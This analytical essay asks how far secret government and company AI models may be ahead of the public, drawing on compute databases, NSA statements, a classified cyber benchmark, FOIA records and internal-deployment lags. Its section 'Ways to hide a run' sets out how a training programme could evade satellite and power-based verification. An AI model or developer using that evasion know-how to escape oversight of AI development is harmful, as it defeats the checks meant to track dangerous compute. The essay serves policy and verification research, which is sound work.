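Epoch estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily secret, since much of it is probably in sites that opened before 2024 or use less than 100 MW, which Epoch mostly leaves out. But the interval is so wide that nobody would notice from this estimate if 1% of the world's chips were missing.

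Pilz and colleagues used a method that depends more on what owners choose to announce. They compiled data on 501 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, using automated web searches, company announcements and existing lists. They estimate that their data covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and their hardware cost estimates could be wrong by a factor of three either way. They could match only about half of the 25 largest training runs to a supercomputer in the dataset.

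In one dataset, the public sector's share of AI computing power had fallen below 20% by 2025. This is only weak evidence against a large government programme, because a classified supercomputer would not appear in company announcements or public rankings. In 2022, China stopped submitting its machines to the Top500, the main international ranking, after earlier announcements had led to American sanctions.

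Chip sales are another source of evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses customs and production figures to estimate how many AI chips each country has. A national total can show that a country is short of chips, but not which buildings its chips went to. It is also little help in finding an American programme, because the United States has more chips than any other country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also examining the records of companies that supply data centres, but those records are often private.

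Rival governments have spies, and their satellites are better than those a research institute can rent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says infrared images could reveal a large computing site even if its owner had disguised it. A programme could therefore be secret from the public but not from other states, as the atomic bomb was. Those states might have their own reasons to say nothing.

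### Ways to hide a run

Data centres are much easier to find than the training runs inside them. Satellite images show that a building is using power, but not whether its chips are being used to train a model, answer customers' questions or both. Epoch often cannot tell who is using a site, because AI companies' contracts with cloud providers are often secret.

The simplest plan for a government is therefore to rent chips from a cloud company. Cloud companies already run separate data centres for classified work, and a large contract to use one need not mention training a model. These companies also have a commercial reason to protect their customers' privacy. But some of the provider's staff would know that a single customer had taken 160,000 chips for three months, and other customers who had wanted those chips might know too.

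A company can hide a training run from the public without special effort. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. That is roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to train one Grok 4 a month, so a 90-day run of that size would use only a third of the site's chips. Outsiders know where the site is, but they can't tell what those chips are doing.

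A government that insisted on its own site could use an ordinary industrial building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that such a building would be easier to hide than an underwater site, because lorries and workers attract no attention there. Its electricity use might not reveal it either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw power around the clock, as do large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses on a smaller scale. Sensors can detect the vibration of cooling fans and compressors, even underground, but they are useful only for confirming a suspicion about a particular place.

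Heat would be harder to hide, because a data centre that draws 225 MW of power also gives off 225 MW of heat. Some Amazon data centres hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside, but Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

The programme could also split training across several sites. Pilz and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models on chips in more than one location. Ten sites with 16,000 chips each would need about 22 MW per site, far below the size at which Epoch normally starts tracking. Satellites would be little help in finding them, since the world already had around 500 data centres larger than 10 MW in 2023. However, training across distant sites is harder, and ten sites have more staff who could reveal the programme.

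The absence of an unexplained giant data centre is weak evidence against a single secret training run, but stronger evidence against a secret programme that has stayed ahead for years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. To keep up by size alone, a hidden programme would have to expand at a similar pace, and each new building would give someone another chance to notice it.

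### A lead in methods

A government with better methods would need less hardware. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, so an agency that discovered these methods early could manage with fewer chips. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g every year, then

lead needed (in years) = log(compute saving) ÷ log(g)

If training efficiency triples each year, a developer needs a lead of log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years, to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the lead needed is 1.3 years. With that lead, the agency in the Grok 4 example would need 16,000 chips, about 22 MW of power and $70 million in rent. Satellites would almost certainly miss an operation of that size.

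The formula assumes that the agency is ahead in everything that makes training more efficient, including the data, the software and many small improvements. A single brilliant discovery, like Cocks's in cryptography, could save as much compute, but an agency can't plan on making one. The formula also leaves out the compute needed for experiments to find the new methods.

The real savings can look much larger. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and has almost the same ECI (148.2 against 147.4). Epoch estimates that it took about 1/86 as much compute to train. Taken literally, this would mean an efficiency gain of about 3,000-fold a year, which is not believable. Grok 4 may have used its compute wastefully, Epoch's estimate for it may be too high, or Moonshot may have trained its model on the answers of stronger ones. In each case, catching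 up with a recent frontier model seems to take far less compute than the Grok 4 example suggests, but this doesn't show that getting ahead would also take little compute.

### What anyone can download

A government could start from an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5 instead of training one from scratch. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the record-holder at the time was not clearly better. The lag rises to six months if the open model's central score must be strictly higher than the closed model's.

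Open-weight models set a rough floor for any secret programme, because an agency can copy one onto a classified network and train it further on its own secret data. A programme whose model is more than about six months behind the public frontier in general ability would be wasting money, because its staff could have downloaded a better one.

The floor may be lower for the United States because many of the strongest open-weight models in Epoch's data are Chinese, and American officials may not trust them with secrets. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, about 11 points below Kimi K2.6, the best open model in the data. Epoch warns that the four-month gap may be an underestimate, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

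The short lag also suggests that methods spread quickly. Developers with far less compute repeatedly match the leading companies within months, which would be difficult if those companies could keep their most important discoveries secret. A four-month lead in methods wouldn't greatly reduce the hardware needed either. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the lead saves about 31% of the compute, and if they become six times as efficient, about 45%. The agency would still need roughly 90,000 to 110,000 chips. Training with a tenth of the compute would require a lead four to six times as long as the companies seem to have over open developers.

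An agency might keep its methods secret for longer than a company can. It sells nothing, so outsiders can't study its models, and its staff can't take what they know to a competitor without risking prison. But GCHQ lost its lead in public-key cryptography because academics found the same ideas independently, and far more people outside government are now trying to make AI training cheaper than were working on ciphers in 1973.

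## What do official statements reveal about the AI that governments use?

Buying frontier AI is much easier for a government than building it in secret, and American officials say they buy it. Their statements are weak evidence on their own, because officials with a secret programme would probably say the same thing. The instructions officials give their own staff are better evidence, since agencies have to act on them.

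### Agencies as customers

In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the deputy director of the NSA, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, he said the agency had used AI for decades but that the abilities of the newest models had made it more eager to get them. He did not say which models it was using, or whether any company had shared an unreleased one. His remark suggests, but only weakly, that the NSA has no full substitute for commercial models, because the agency also defends military networks and would want to study every model a hacker might use, even if it had a stronger one.

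The NSA's research director, Gilbert Herrera, was more direct in a 2024 interview with WIRED. The interviewer mentioned that intelligence agencies had invented public-key cryptography in secret, and asked whether they had done the same with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Herrera replied that the NSA could not have built them because it could not use Americans' data and did not have the money. He had heard that Microsoft was spending $10 billion a quarter on its computing platforms.

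The argument about money is convincing for a whole research programme, but less so for a single model the size of Grok 4, because renting the chips would take less than 1% of the American intelligence budget. The argument about data is more believable than the amount of free training text online might suggest. Fortune (2024) reported concerns about the privacy of Americans whose data might be embedded in a language model, even when agencies were only adopting models built in Silicon Valley.

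Herrera had also sounded impressed by commercial AI in earlier interviews. The headline of The Record's *The NSA's research chief on emerging tech*, from May 2023, describes him as seeing "beyond belief" leaps in AI, and he told MeriTalk that ChatGPT was "a fundamental change". He could have been acting, but a research director who had seen something better years before would have had no need to volunteer his surprise.

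Current and former officials told The New York Times that the NSA has been using versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally. Defense One relays their account that the agency is using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute that began in June 2026, so at least some of its staff were relying on a model that a company could switch off. It is unknown whether they had an equally good alternative.

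The clearest official evidence is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. He told the national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and to customise or develop their own where commercial products would not meet their security or mission needs. He gave them 120 days to speed up their purchasing, with the aim of "closing the capability gap" between what the public can use and what their own staff can use. That instruction makes sense only if many of those staff have less capable AI than the public. He also told the agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, which suggests that they rely on AI supplied by companies.

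Trump's memorandum does not rule out that a small group has better AI. It covers the national security workforce as a whole, and a classified annex was due within 90 days, by 3 September.

### How far behind the public?

In two reported cases, government agencies got OpenAI's models after the public did. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put GPT-4 on a top-secret network cut off from the internet, almost 14 months after OpenAI released the model to the public. Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models improve by 6 ECI points a year, so a delay of that length corresponds to about 7 points. In August 2026, according to Defense One, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to federal customers through its government-approved enterprise service. OpenAI had released them to the public in July.

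The 14-month wait and the later wait of about one month are not really comparable, because the GPT-5.6 service is for ordinary government work. A top-secret network needs its own chips in its own guarded buildings, and engineers have to bring in each new model by hand and get it approved.

Those chips may be scarce. The press has reported shortages on classified networks, and Trump's memorandum is consistent with those reports. It gave officials 90 days to draw up a plan for "adequate access to advanced computing resources" across the national security agencies, including new high-security AI computing facilities. An agency with a secret frontier model would already need a large facility like this. One agency could have plenty of chips while the others have too few, but then sharing would be the obvious first step, and the memorandum does tell agencies to start exchanging data and models.

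### What could still be ahead

Agencies that buy their general-purpose models could still be ahead of everyone else at particular tasks. A tool that finds flaws in one make of router, or recognises a submarine by its sound, needs less compute than a frontier model and may never appear in public. The NSA has the staff to build such tools. Its podcast *The Cutting Edge of Classified* (2024) describes the agency's research directorate as the largest in-house research group in the American intelligence community and features one of the agency's experts on language models.

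Secret data could give an agency another advantage. No company can train on the agency's intercepted messages, captured malware or decades of intelligence reports, so a commercial or open-weight model adapted with them could be the best in the world at translating a rare dialect or spotting a particular group of hackers. The adapted model would probably be no better than the original at most other tasks, and might be worse.

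Agencies can also get versions of commercial models with fewer restrictions. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that refuse less often when given classified material. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with key cyber-safety filters turned off. Without the filters, a model may help with a hacking task that the public version would refuse. On that task, the government has access to much more capability than the public does, but no more than the company that made the model.

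The government could know things about such a model that its maker does not. Anthropic can measure how well Mythos finds flaws in ordinary software, but it cannot know how well the model performs against a foreign military network unless an agency tells it. Some of the most important facts about commercial AI models could therefore be state secrets, even though the models are not.

The history of DES suggests that a long government lead is most believable in codebreaking, where success would not show up in any public benchmark.

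### The classified test

The American government also has a formal process for judging commercial models, and most of it is secret. Trump set it up in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on 2 June 2026.

Under the order, the NSA and other agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyber operations and to set a threshold on it. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its own model scored.

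The second part of the process is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials and the developer choose those partners together. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

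Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers can refuse to give the NSA access to a model but cannot opt out of the agency's assessment. It quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, complaining that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark. In practice, the NSA can test a released model without the developer's help, but it normally needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one.

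Keeping the test itself secret is sensible, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on published questions, and the questions might reveal which weaknesses the NSA worries about or exploits. These reasons apply much less to the threshold or the list of covered models. Tech Policy Press calls the result a "classified yardstick". If the NSA published even one score for a well-known model, outsiders could start to compare its judgement with public benchmarks.

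The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities. A model that was extraordinarily good at biology or AI research but mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold, so a model left off the list is not necessarily behind the frontier.

### The unpublished framework

On 4 August the White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan reports that those at the meeting agreed to it and that the administration did not plan to publish it. Information about its terms comes from unnamed sources and other press reports. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Officials keep submitted models in high-security environments and log access to them in detail.

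Nolan and Defense One both report that the scheme does not cover open-weight models. The exclusion makes sense because the scheme relies on developers controlling access, and anyone can copy an open-weight model once it is released. But it leaves out the Chinese models that officials in Washington worry about most.

Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results, or even say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". His statement is useful evidence that the review was operating, but a company that had a bad experience or refused to take part would have less reason to mention it.

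Outsiders cannot reliably identify a covered model by how it is released. A company might give a model to a few cyber defenders first because the NSA has designated it, but companies were already doing this before the order and would have their own reasons to continue.

### What the refusal to publish gave away

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless one of nine exemptions applies. It sued on 1 September. The group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the public deserves to know the rules, the companies involved and the legal basis. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the value of the records "is measured in weeks", because new models were already going through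 the review.

The first records arrived within two weeks of the lawsuit, but nearly all of the 132 pages were blacked out. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed almost nothing except that two White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

The second reply, on 30 October, contained no records at all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter, in which officials withheld all 60 pages they had found. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal. The government had to supply an index of what it was withholding:

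| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, in this case a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and exemption 5 covers internal discussions and legal advice.

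The index is more informative than the 132 blacked-out pages. The rules for reviewing the world's most powerful AI models are seven pages long, which leaves little room for detailed definitions and supports the complaint that the main terms are vague. But the technical details could be in another document.

The 28 messages identify partners whom the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The first is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were already clearing partners while still writing the rules. The export-control dispute may explain this. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, and one of the 28 records is a letter from that department. This is only a guess, since the index doesn't name any model.

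The index also doesn't show how many models the government had designated. Twenty-eight messages in 12 weeks could concern a dozen models, or one model with a changing list of partners. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. That phrase doesn't establish how sensitive the framework is, because it matches neither the standard for Top Secret, "exceptionally grave damage", nor the standard for Secret, "serious damage".

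Some of the secrecy appears to be a choice. TechRadar quotes a White House spokesperson as saying the administration would not necessarily share even unclassified material with everyone. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the exemptions were valid.

### Models that the government may not see

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in *Under the Radar* that the government may know less about frontier AI than the companies do. It says that company staff use their best models for months before anyone outside hears of them, and that the review in the executive order covers only models that a company plans to release. It estimates that in early 2026 the top companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier.

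For Heron, the hypothetical model that finished training on 1 March and went to forty security firms on 1 May, the voluntary 30 days would begin on 1 April at the earliest. By then the company's staff would have been using Heron for more than three weeks. If the company had kept Heron to itself, the 30 days would never have begun, and officials might not have heard of the model at all.

The institute admits that the order might address this, because it lets developers consult the government about models "under development", which officials could interpret to include early access. The institute was unsure whether they would. Nolan reports that companies were told to submit models as close to launch as possible, which suggests that officials would not.

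Another reported rule could make companies even slower to submit their models for review. According to an Axios report that Nolan cites, access for employees "would be limited" during the review. If this means the developer's own staff, as Nolan thinks it may, a company that submitted a model early would lose weeks of internal use. A company that relies on its best model to write code and run experiments would then have a strong reason to wait.

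The America First Policy Institute probably exaggerates when it calls undisclosed models entirely unknown to the government. It is arguing for new rules, and it cannot know what companies tell officials in private. NSPM-11 also requires agencies to seek partnerships with willing AI companies to protect their models from theft. These partnerships can include vetting staff and testing security together. Officials doing this work could learn a good deal about an unreleased model, but only if the company consents. The institute gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, which has never released a model and so has given the review nothing to examine.

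The institute proposes extending the voluntary framework to undisclosed models, requiring the top companies to hand over such models as soon as they beat the company's previous best, or having companies report their abilities regularly, perhaps every month. These proposals are also evidence about the government's own AI, because a think tank with good connections to the administration would hardly campaign for monthly reports if it believed that the government already had better models or knew what the companies had.

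### How official remarks mislead

Officials who have seen secret information often describe it briefly, and the details they leave out can change the meaning. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Mythos had broken into classified systems "in hours". An official gave the Associated Press a narrower account.

Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so somebody would usually have to give an AI model access to them, although Warner's version sounds as if an AI had attacked the government from outside and beaten its best defences. In many authorised security tests, the testers start with an ordinary user's account and see how far they can get. Getting past the limits of such an account in hours would be a serious warning, but it is much easier than breaking in with no access at all. The NSA's reported use of Mythos to test military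 defences would fit this kind of test.

To judge a claim like Warner's, an outsider would need to know where the model started, what tools and human help it had, how many systems it tried, and how long expert human testers take to do the same. The phrase "in hours" gives none of this information. If a good human team also needs hours, the result is better evidence about the network's security than about the AI's ability.

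Senators have access to secret briefings, so it is reasonable to treat Warner's remark as evidence that something real alarmed officials. But a senator who wants better defences has a reason to choose the most alarming summary, while an official responsible for those defences has a reason to choose the most reassuring one. When they disagree, it is safest to conclude only what both accept.

Less dramatic words, such as "access", can also mislead. When Kosiba said that the NSA wanted "access", he could have meant using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or borrowing it for security tests, as Defense One explains. If the NSA uses the company's service, the company can cut it off at any time and may be able to see how the agency's staff use the model. With its own copy, the agency can keep working in private. A headline about NSA access therefore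 reveals little unless readers know which kind it is.

Critics of the government also simplify. Protect Democracy writes that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, and Marcus describes the framework as deciding which models "can be released", but the order rules out a licensing requirement. The critics still have a point, because the administration used export controls that same month to stop Anthropic from offering two models to foreigners, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. After that, a company might reasonably treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

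### Budgets

Spending is harder to exaggerate than ability, but most of the figures are secret. The American government publishes its total intelligence budget but hardly anything about how agencies divide it. The best public view of the details dates from 2013, when The Washington Post published parts of a secret budget that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The NSA's share was $10.8 billion. In the budget document, the head of American intelligence wrote of investing in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities", without saying what they were.

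The leaked figure helps explain Herrera's complaint about money. A dedicated data centre for a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $6.8 billion, more than 60% of the NSA's budget that year. The budget has probably grown since, and the agency could spread the cost over several years. But a project of that size would compete for money with most of its other work, and many people in the agency and in Congress would have to know about it.

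A more recent report, citing two unnamed sources, says that the NSA's testing of AI has cost billions of dollars. That is surprising, because it is more than the cost of renting the chips to train a model the size of Grok 4, and running a company's model through a benchmark should be far cheaper. The figure might include new buildings, several years of contracts, or a huge effort to search military software for flaws with thousands of copies of a model. It might also be wrong. Because the report gives no breakdown and describes testing AI rather than training it, it is weak evidence of any secret model.

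### Procurement notices

Governments publish many of their contracts, which can show what they are buying and from whom. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Even the full amount for one company would cover less than a third of the chip rental for a training run the size of Grok 4's, so the agreements look like purchases of existing models, with some adaptation, rather than funding for a new one. However, a contract for a secret model would be classified and therefore missing from the public record.

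Researchers have used the same kind of evidence to study China, where officials say less in public. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University searched more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 for their study *Harnessed Lightning* (2021). They found 343 contracts for AI equipment and estimated that the Chinese military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. Much of that money went on specific jobs, such as analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need repair and guiding uncrewed vehicles. A 2022 follow-up identified 97 AI chips in the records, nearly all designed by American companies.

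These records predate ChatGPT, so they can't show whether China later started a large secret programme. Newer tenders suggest that its military also relies on commercial models. In October 2025 Reuters reported on about a dozen tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. A military with a much better model of its own would have little reason to ask suppliers for DeepSeek, at least for routine work.

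Tenders are most useful for finding out what a military lacks. They describe what it wants to buy, but suppliers may fail to deliver or exaggerate what they have delivered. The most sensitive contracts are also the least likely to be published. A public notice for an ordinary product is therefore good evidence that some units need it, but not that the military has nothing better elsewhere.

### Patent secrecy orders

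The American patent office reports how many patent applications are under secrecy orders, which the Invention Secrecy Act allows. The number has been around 6,000 in recent years, but it is nearly useless for estimating how much AI technology is secret.

The published totals don't show what the inventions are, so an increase of fifty orders could come from AI, radar or explosives. Many of the orders are old, because the government can renew them every year, and many cover work it paid for. A breakthrough in AI might not add any orders, because AI companies mostly protect their methods by keeping them secret, and an agency doesn't need a patent to keep a method it develops in secret.

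Outsiders occasionally learn what a secrecy order covered because the inventor complains. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order for an encryption device at the NSA's request. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months. The NSA was clearly worried about academic cryptography at the time, but outsiders could not have learned this from the total number of orders.

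## How far ahead of the public are the companies' own models?

AI companies leave clearer public evidence than governments do, because they eventually want to sell what they have built. For a few well-known models, outsiders can work out roughly when the model first existed, when the public learned what it could do, and when people could start using it. In the table, a question mark means the date or lag is uncertain, and a dash means there is no reliable date.

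| Model | Finished or first used internally | Abilities disclosed | Restricted release | Public release | Disclosure lag | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (?) | March 2023 | — | March 2023 | 7 months (?) | 7 months (?) |
| o1 | November 2023 or earlier (?) | September 2024 | — | September 2024 | 10 months or more (?) | 10 months or more (?) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January to April 2024 (?) | June 2024 | — | June 2024 | 2 to 5 months (?) | 2 to 5 months (?) |
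| o3 | By December 2024 (?) | December 2024 | — | April 2025 | Unknown | 4 months or more |
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | By July 2025 (?) | July 2025 | — | After August 2025 (?) | Unknown | More than 1 month |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (?) | April 2026 | April 2026 | None planned | 1 month (?) | No end date |
| GPT-6 Astra | By early August 2026 (?) | 7 August 2026, in part | 3 September 2026 | September 2026 | Unknown | 1 month or more |

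Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, writes in *How useful is the information you get* that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says the model was available inside the company six months before release. The two figures are compatible, since a freshly pretrained model needs more work before staff can do much with it.

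The lag for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, depends on the starting point. Shlegeris counts ten months from November 2023, when the press first reported on a secret OpenAI project called Q*. But in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the first convincing results to the middle of 2023. Counting from then, OpenAI was about 14 months ahead of the public. This is the lag for the method, though. The o1 model itself must have come later, and its own lag could be much shorter than ten months.

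The Sonnet dates come from a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained the model nine to twelve months earlier. He didn't say whether he meant the version released in June 2024 or the improved one from October. If he meant the October version, Anthropic released it six to nine months after training it.

OpenAI's olympiad model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reported in late August that OpenAI would not release the model for months. A model like this can be far ahead in one subject without being the one staff would choose for daily work.

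Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview about a month after its staff started using it, but did not plan to release the model. In June 2026, the public instead got Claude Fable 5, which the America First Policy Institute describes as a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in cyber operations, biology, AI research and some other areas. Treating Fable's release as the end of Mythos's release lag therefore ignores the abilities that matter most to governments.

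Of the recent models, GPT-6 Astra has the least clear start date for internal use. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk, and it paused some internal work on the model. Staff must have had a usable version by then, but the announcement does not show for how long.

Most of the start dates are the latest possible, so most of the lags are minimums. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this lack of information among the main gaps in the evidence about AI development, and finds it worst for systems that only a company's own staff use. Like the earlier table of historical secrets, this table leaves out anything nobody has disclosed.

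With so few reliable dates, any trend is uncertain. The delay before disclosure seems to have shrunk, from seven months or more for GPT-4 to about one month for Mythos Preview. The release lag shows no similar improvement. OpenAI described its o3 model months before anyone could buy it, and Anthropic described Mythos Preview without intending to sell it to the public.

### Two estimates of about two months

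The America First Policy Institute gives the most direct estimate of the undisclosed lead, about two months for early 2026. It does not explain how it arrived at this number, so the estimate is only an informed guess. The institute attributes the delay to the weeks staff need to teach a new model to refuse harmful requests, improve it at important tasks and build the systems that make it cheap enough to run for millions of customers. Two months is a believable length for this work and is in the same range as the better-documented lags in the table.

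Even if two months is the right average, it will be wrong on most days. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and reveals each one two months later. For two months out of every three, its staff have a model that is a whole generation, or three months of progress, ahead of anything the public knows about. For the remaining month they have nothing better than the public's best model. The average lead is

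(2 × 3 + 1 × 0) ÷ 3 = 2 months

but the actual lead is always either three months or zero. In practice it would be less abrupt, because staff can try out half-trained versions. Two honest employees could still give very different answers to the same question if someone asked them a few weeks apart.

Shlegeris's estimate of about 2.5 months is for the value of inside information, so it doesn't independently confirm how far ahead the companies' models are. He imagines a crystal ball that shows him everything he will know about AI in n months, and asks how large n would have to be for it to be as useful as a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, with all the private information that comes with it. He says that company staff he has asked tend to give answers similar to his.

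"Useful" here means useful for making AI go well. He would most value private information about how companies train their models to behave and whether the people in charge would make good decisions under pressure. He ranks advance knowledge of what models can do lower, and he doubts that staff now learn about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders do, because companies release models soon after testing them. A company could offer him 2.5 months of useful foresight whether its models were six months ahead of public ones in ability or not ahead at all.

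Shlegeris is also an unusual outsider because he talks to company researchers all the time and hears plenty of gossip. The same job would teach an ordinary reader of the news far more than it would teach him. But an employee mostly learns the secrets of one company. Shlegeris points out that ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who built it, and that DeepSeek's V3 model was better than most staff at American companies had expected.

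The two figures are close only by coincidence. Only the institute's is relevant to how far ahead the hidden models are, and unlike the other, it has no stated basis.

### Why companies stopped waiting

OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months because nobody else was close to releasing anything like it. A model held back that long today loses much of its value. At the recent rate of about 14 ECI points a year, the public frontier would move about 8 points in seven months, and customers might already have gone to a rival. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's lead has shrunk so much since ChatGPT that it probably can't hold a model back that long again.

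Methods are easier to keep private than models, but competition has made secret methods less common too. Shlegeris gives the example of the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. OpenAI and Anthropic knew about them before Google DeepMind published them. OpenAI also kept quiet about training models to reason step by step, although Shlegeris has heard that it wrongly assumed its rivals already knew. He suspects the companies have fewer such secrets now, partly because open-weight models have stayed so close behind.

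This argument depends on the leading companies being roughly level. If one of them pulled clearly ahead, it could delay releasing its best model, and that model would still be the best available when it came out.

### What could make them wait again

A company whose model is good at AI research has a reason not to release it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, eleven of whom worked or had worked at frontier companies. They asked what companies would do with models that could meaningfully speed up AI development. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company's culture.

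The abstract gives a higher figure, 17 out of 25, for the looser prediction that companies or governments would increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. Half is the better figure to quote because it comes from a more definite question.

The most common reason participants gave for expecting secrecy, in 12 interviews, was that selling a better research tool would help a company's competitors. In ten interviews, participants pointed to the shortage of computing power, since chips that are answering customers' questions can't also run experiments. One former frontier-company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. At that ratio, a company would have to charge customers ten times its computing costs to make selling the model as profitable as using it for its own research.

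Six interviews included concerns about security, such as copying. Rivals can train a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation, so every public release gives them something to copy. A PhD student in the study expected companies to respond by distilling their own best models and selling only the cheaper copies. The public would then get new models as often as before, but never the strongest ones, so release dates alone would show no delay.

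There are also strong arguments that companies won't keep their best models to themselves. Companies' need for revenue and investment came up in ten interviews, and the founder of a start-up in the study said that "Holding a model back is expensive." Governments came up in seven, because they might demand access or force a company to open up. A current frontier-company researcher in the study expected the FBI to raid a company that kept such a model to itself. The same researcher thought companies would gain more by trading with the rest of the world, since they know far less than their customers about every field except AI.

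The study is more useful as a source of arguments than as a poll. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, but only 25 agreed to take part, ten of them through personal contacts or recommendations. Even with a random sample of 20, the true share expecting secrecy could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. They also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort the participants' answers into categories. The participants were predicting what companies would do with future models, not reporting what their employers were already doing.

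Companies already keep some models in-house for more ordinary reasons. AI Frontiers mentions a coding assistant that Google trained on its private data and gives only to its engineers. It may be no more capable in general than the models Google sells.

Safety failures can also lengthen the lag if the company delays a model after training it. Exame (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to give itself more time to meet its safety criteria. The public waits longer for a model that already exists, and staff may go on using it in the meantime. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. That delays the capability itself, so the public falls no further behind. News that a company has "slowed down" could refer to either kind of delay, so anyone estimating what the company is hiding needs to know which stage it delayed.

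The America First Policy Institute thinks that giving models to cyber defenders first has probably widened the gap between what companies have and what the public can use. Such restricted releases probably do lengthen the release lag, the time before the public can use a model. But they may shorten the disclosure lag, the time before the public learns that the model exists, because a company can hardly hide a model it has given to dozens of outside organisations.

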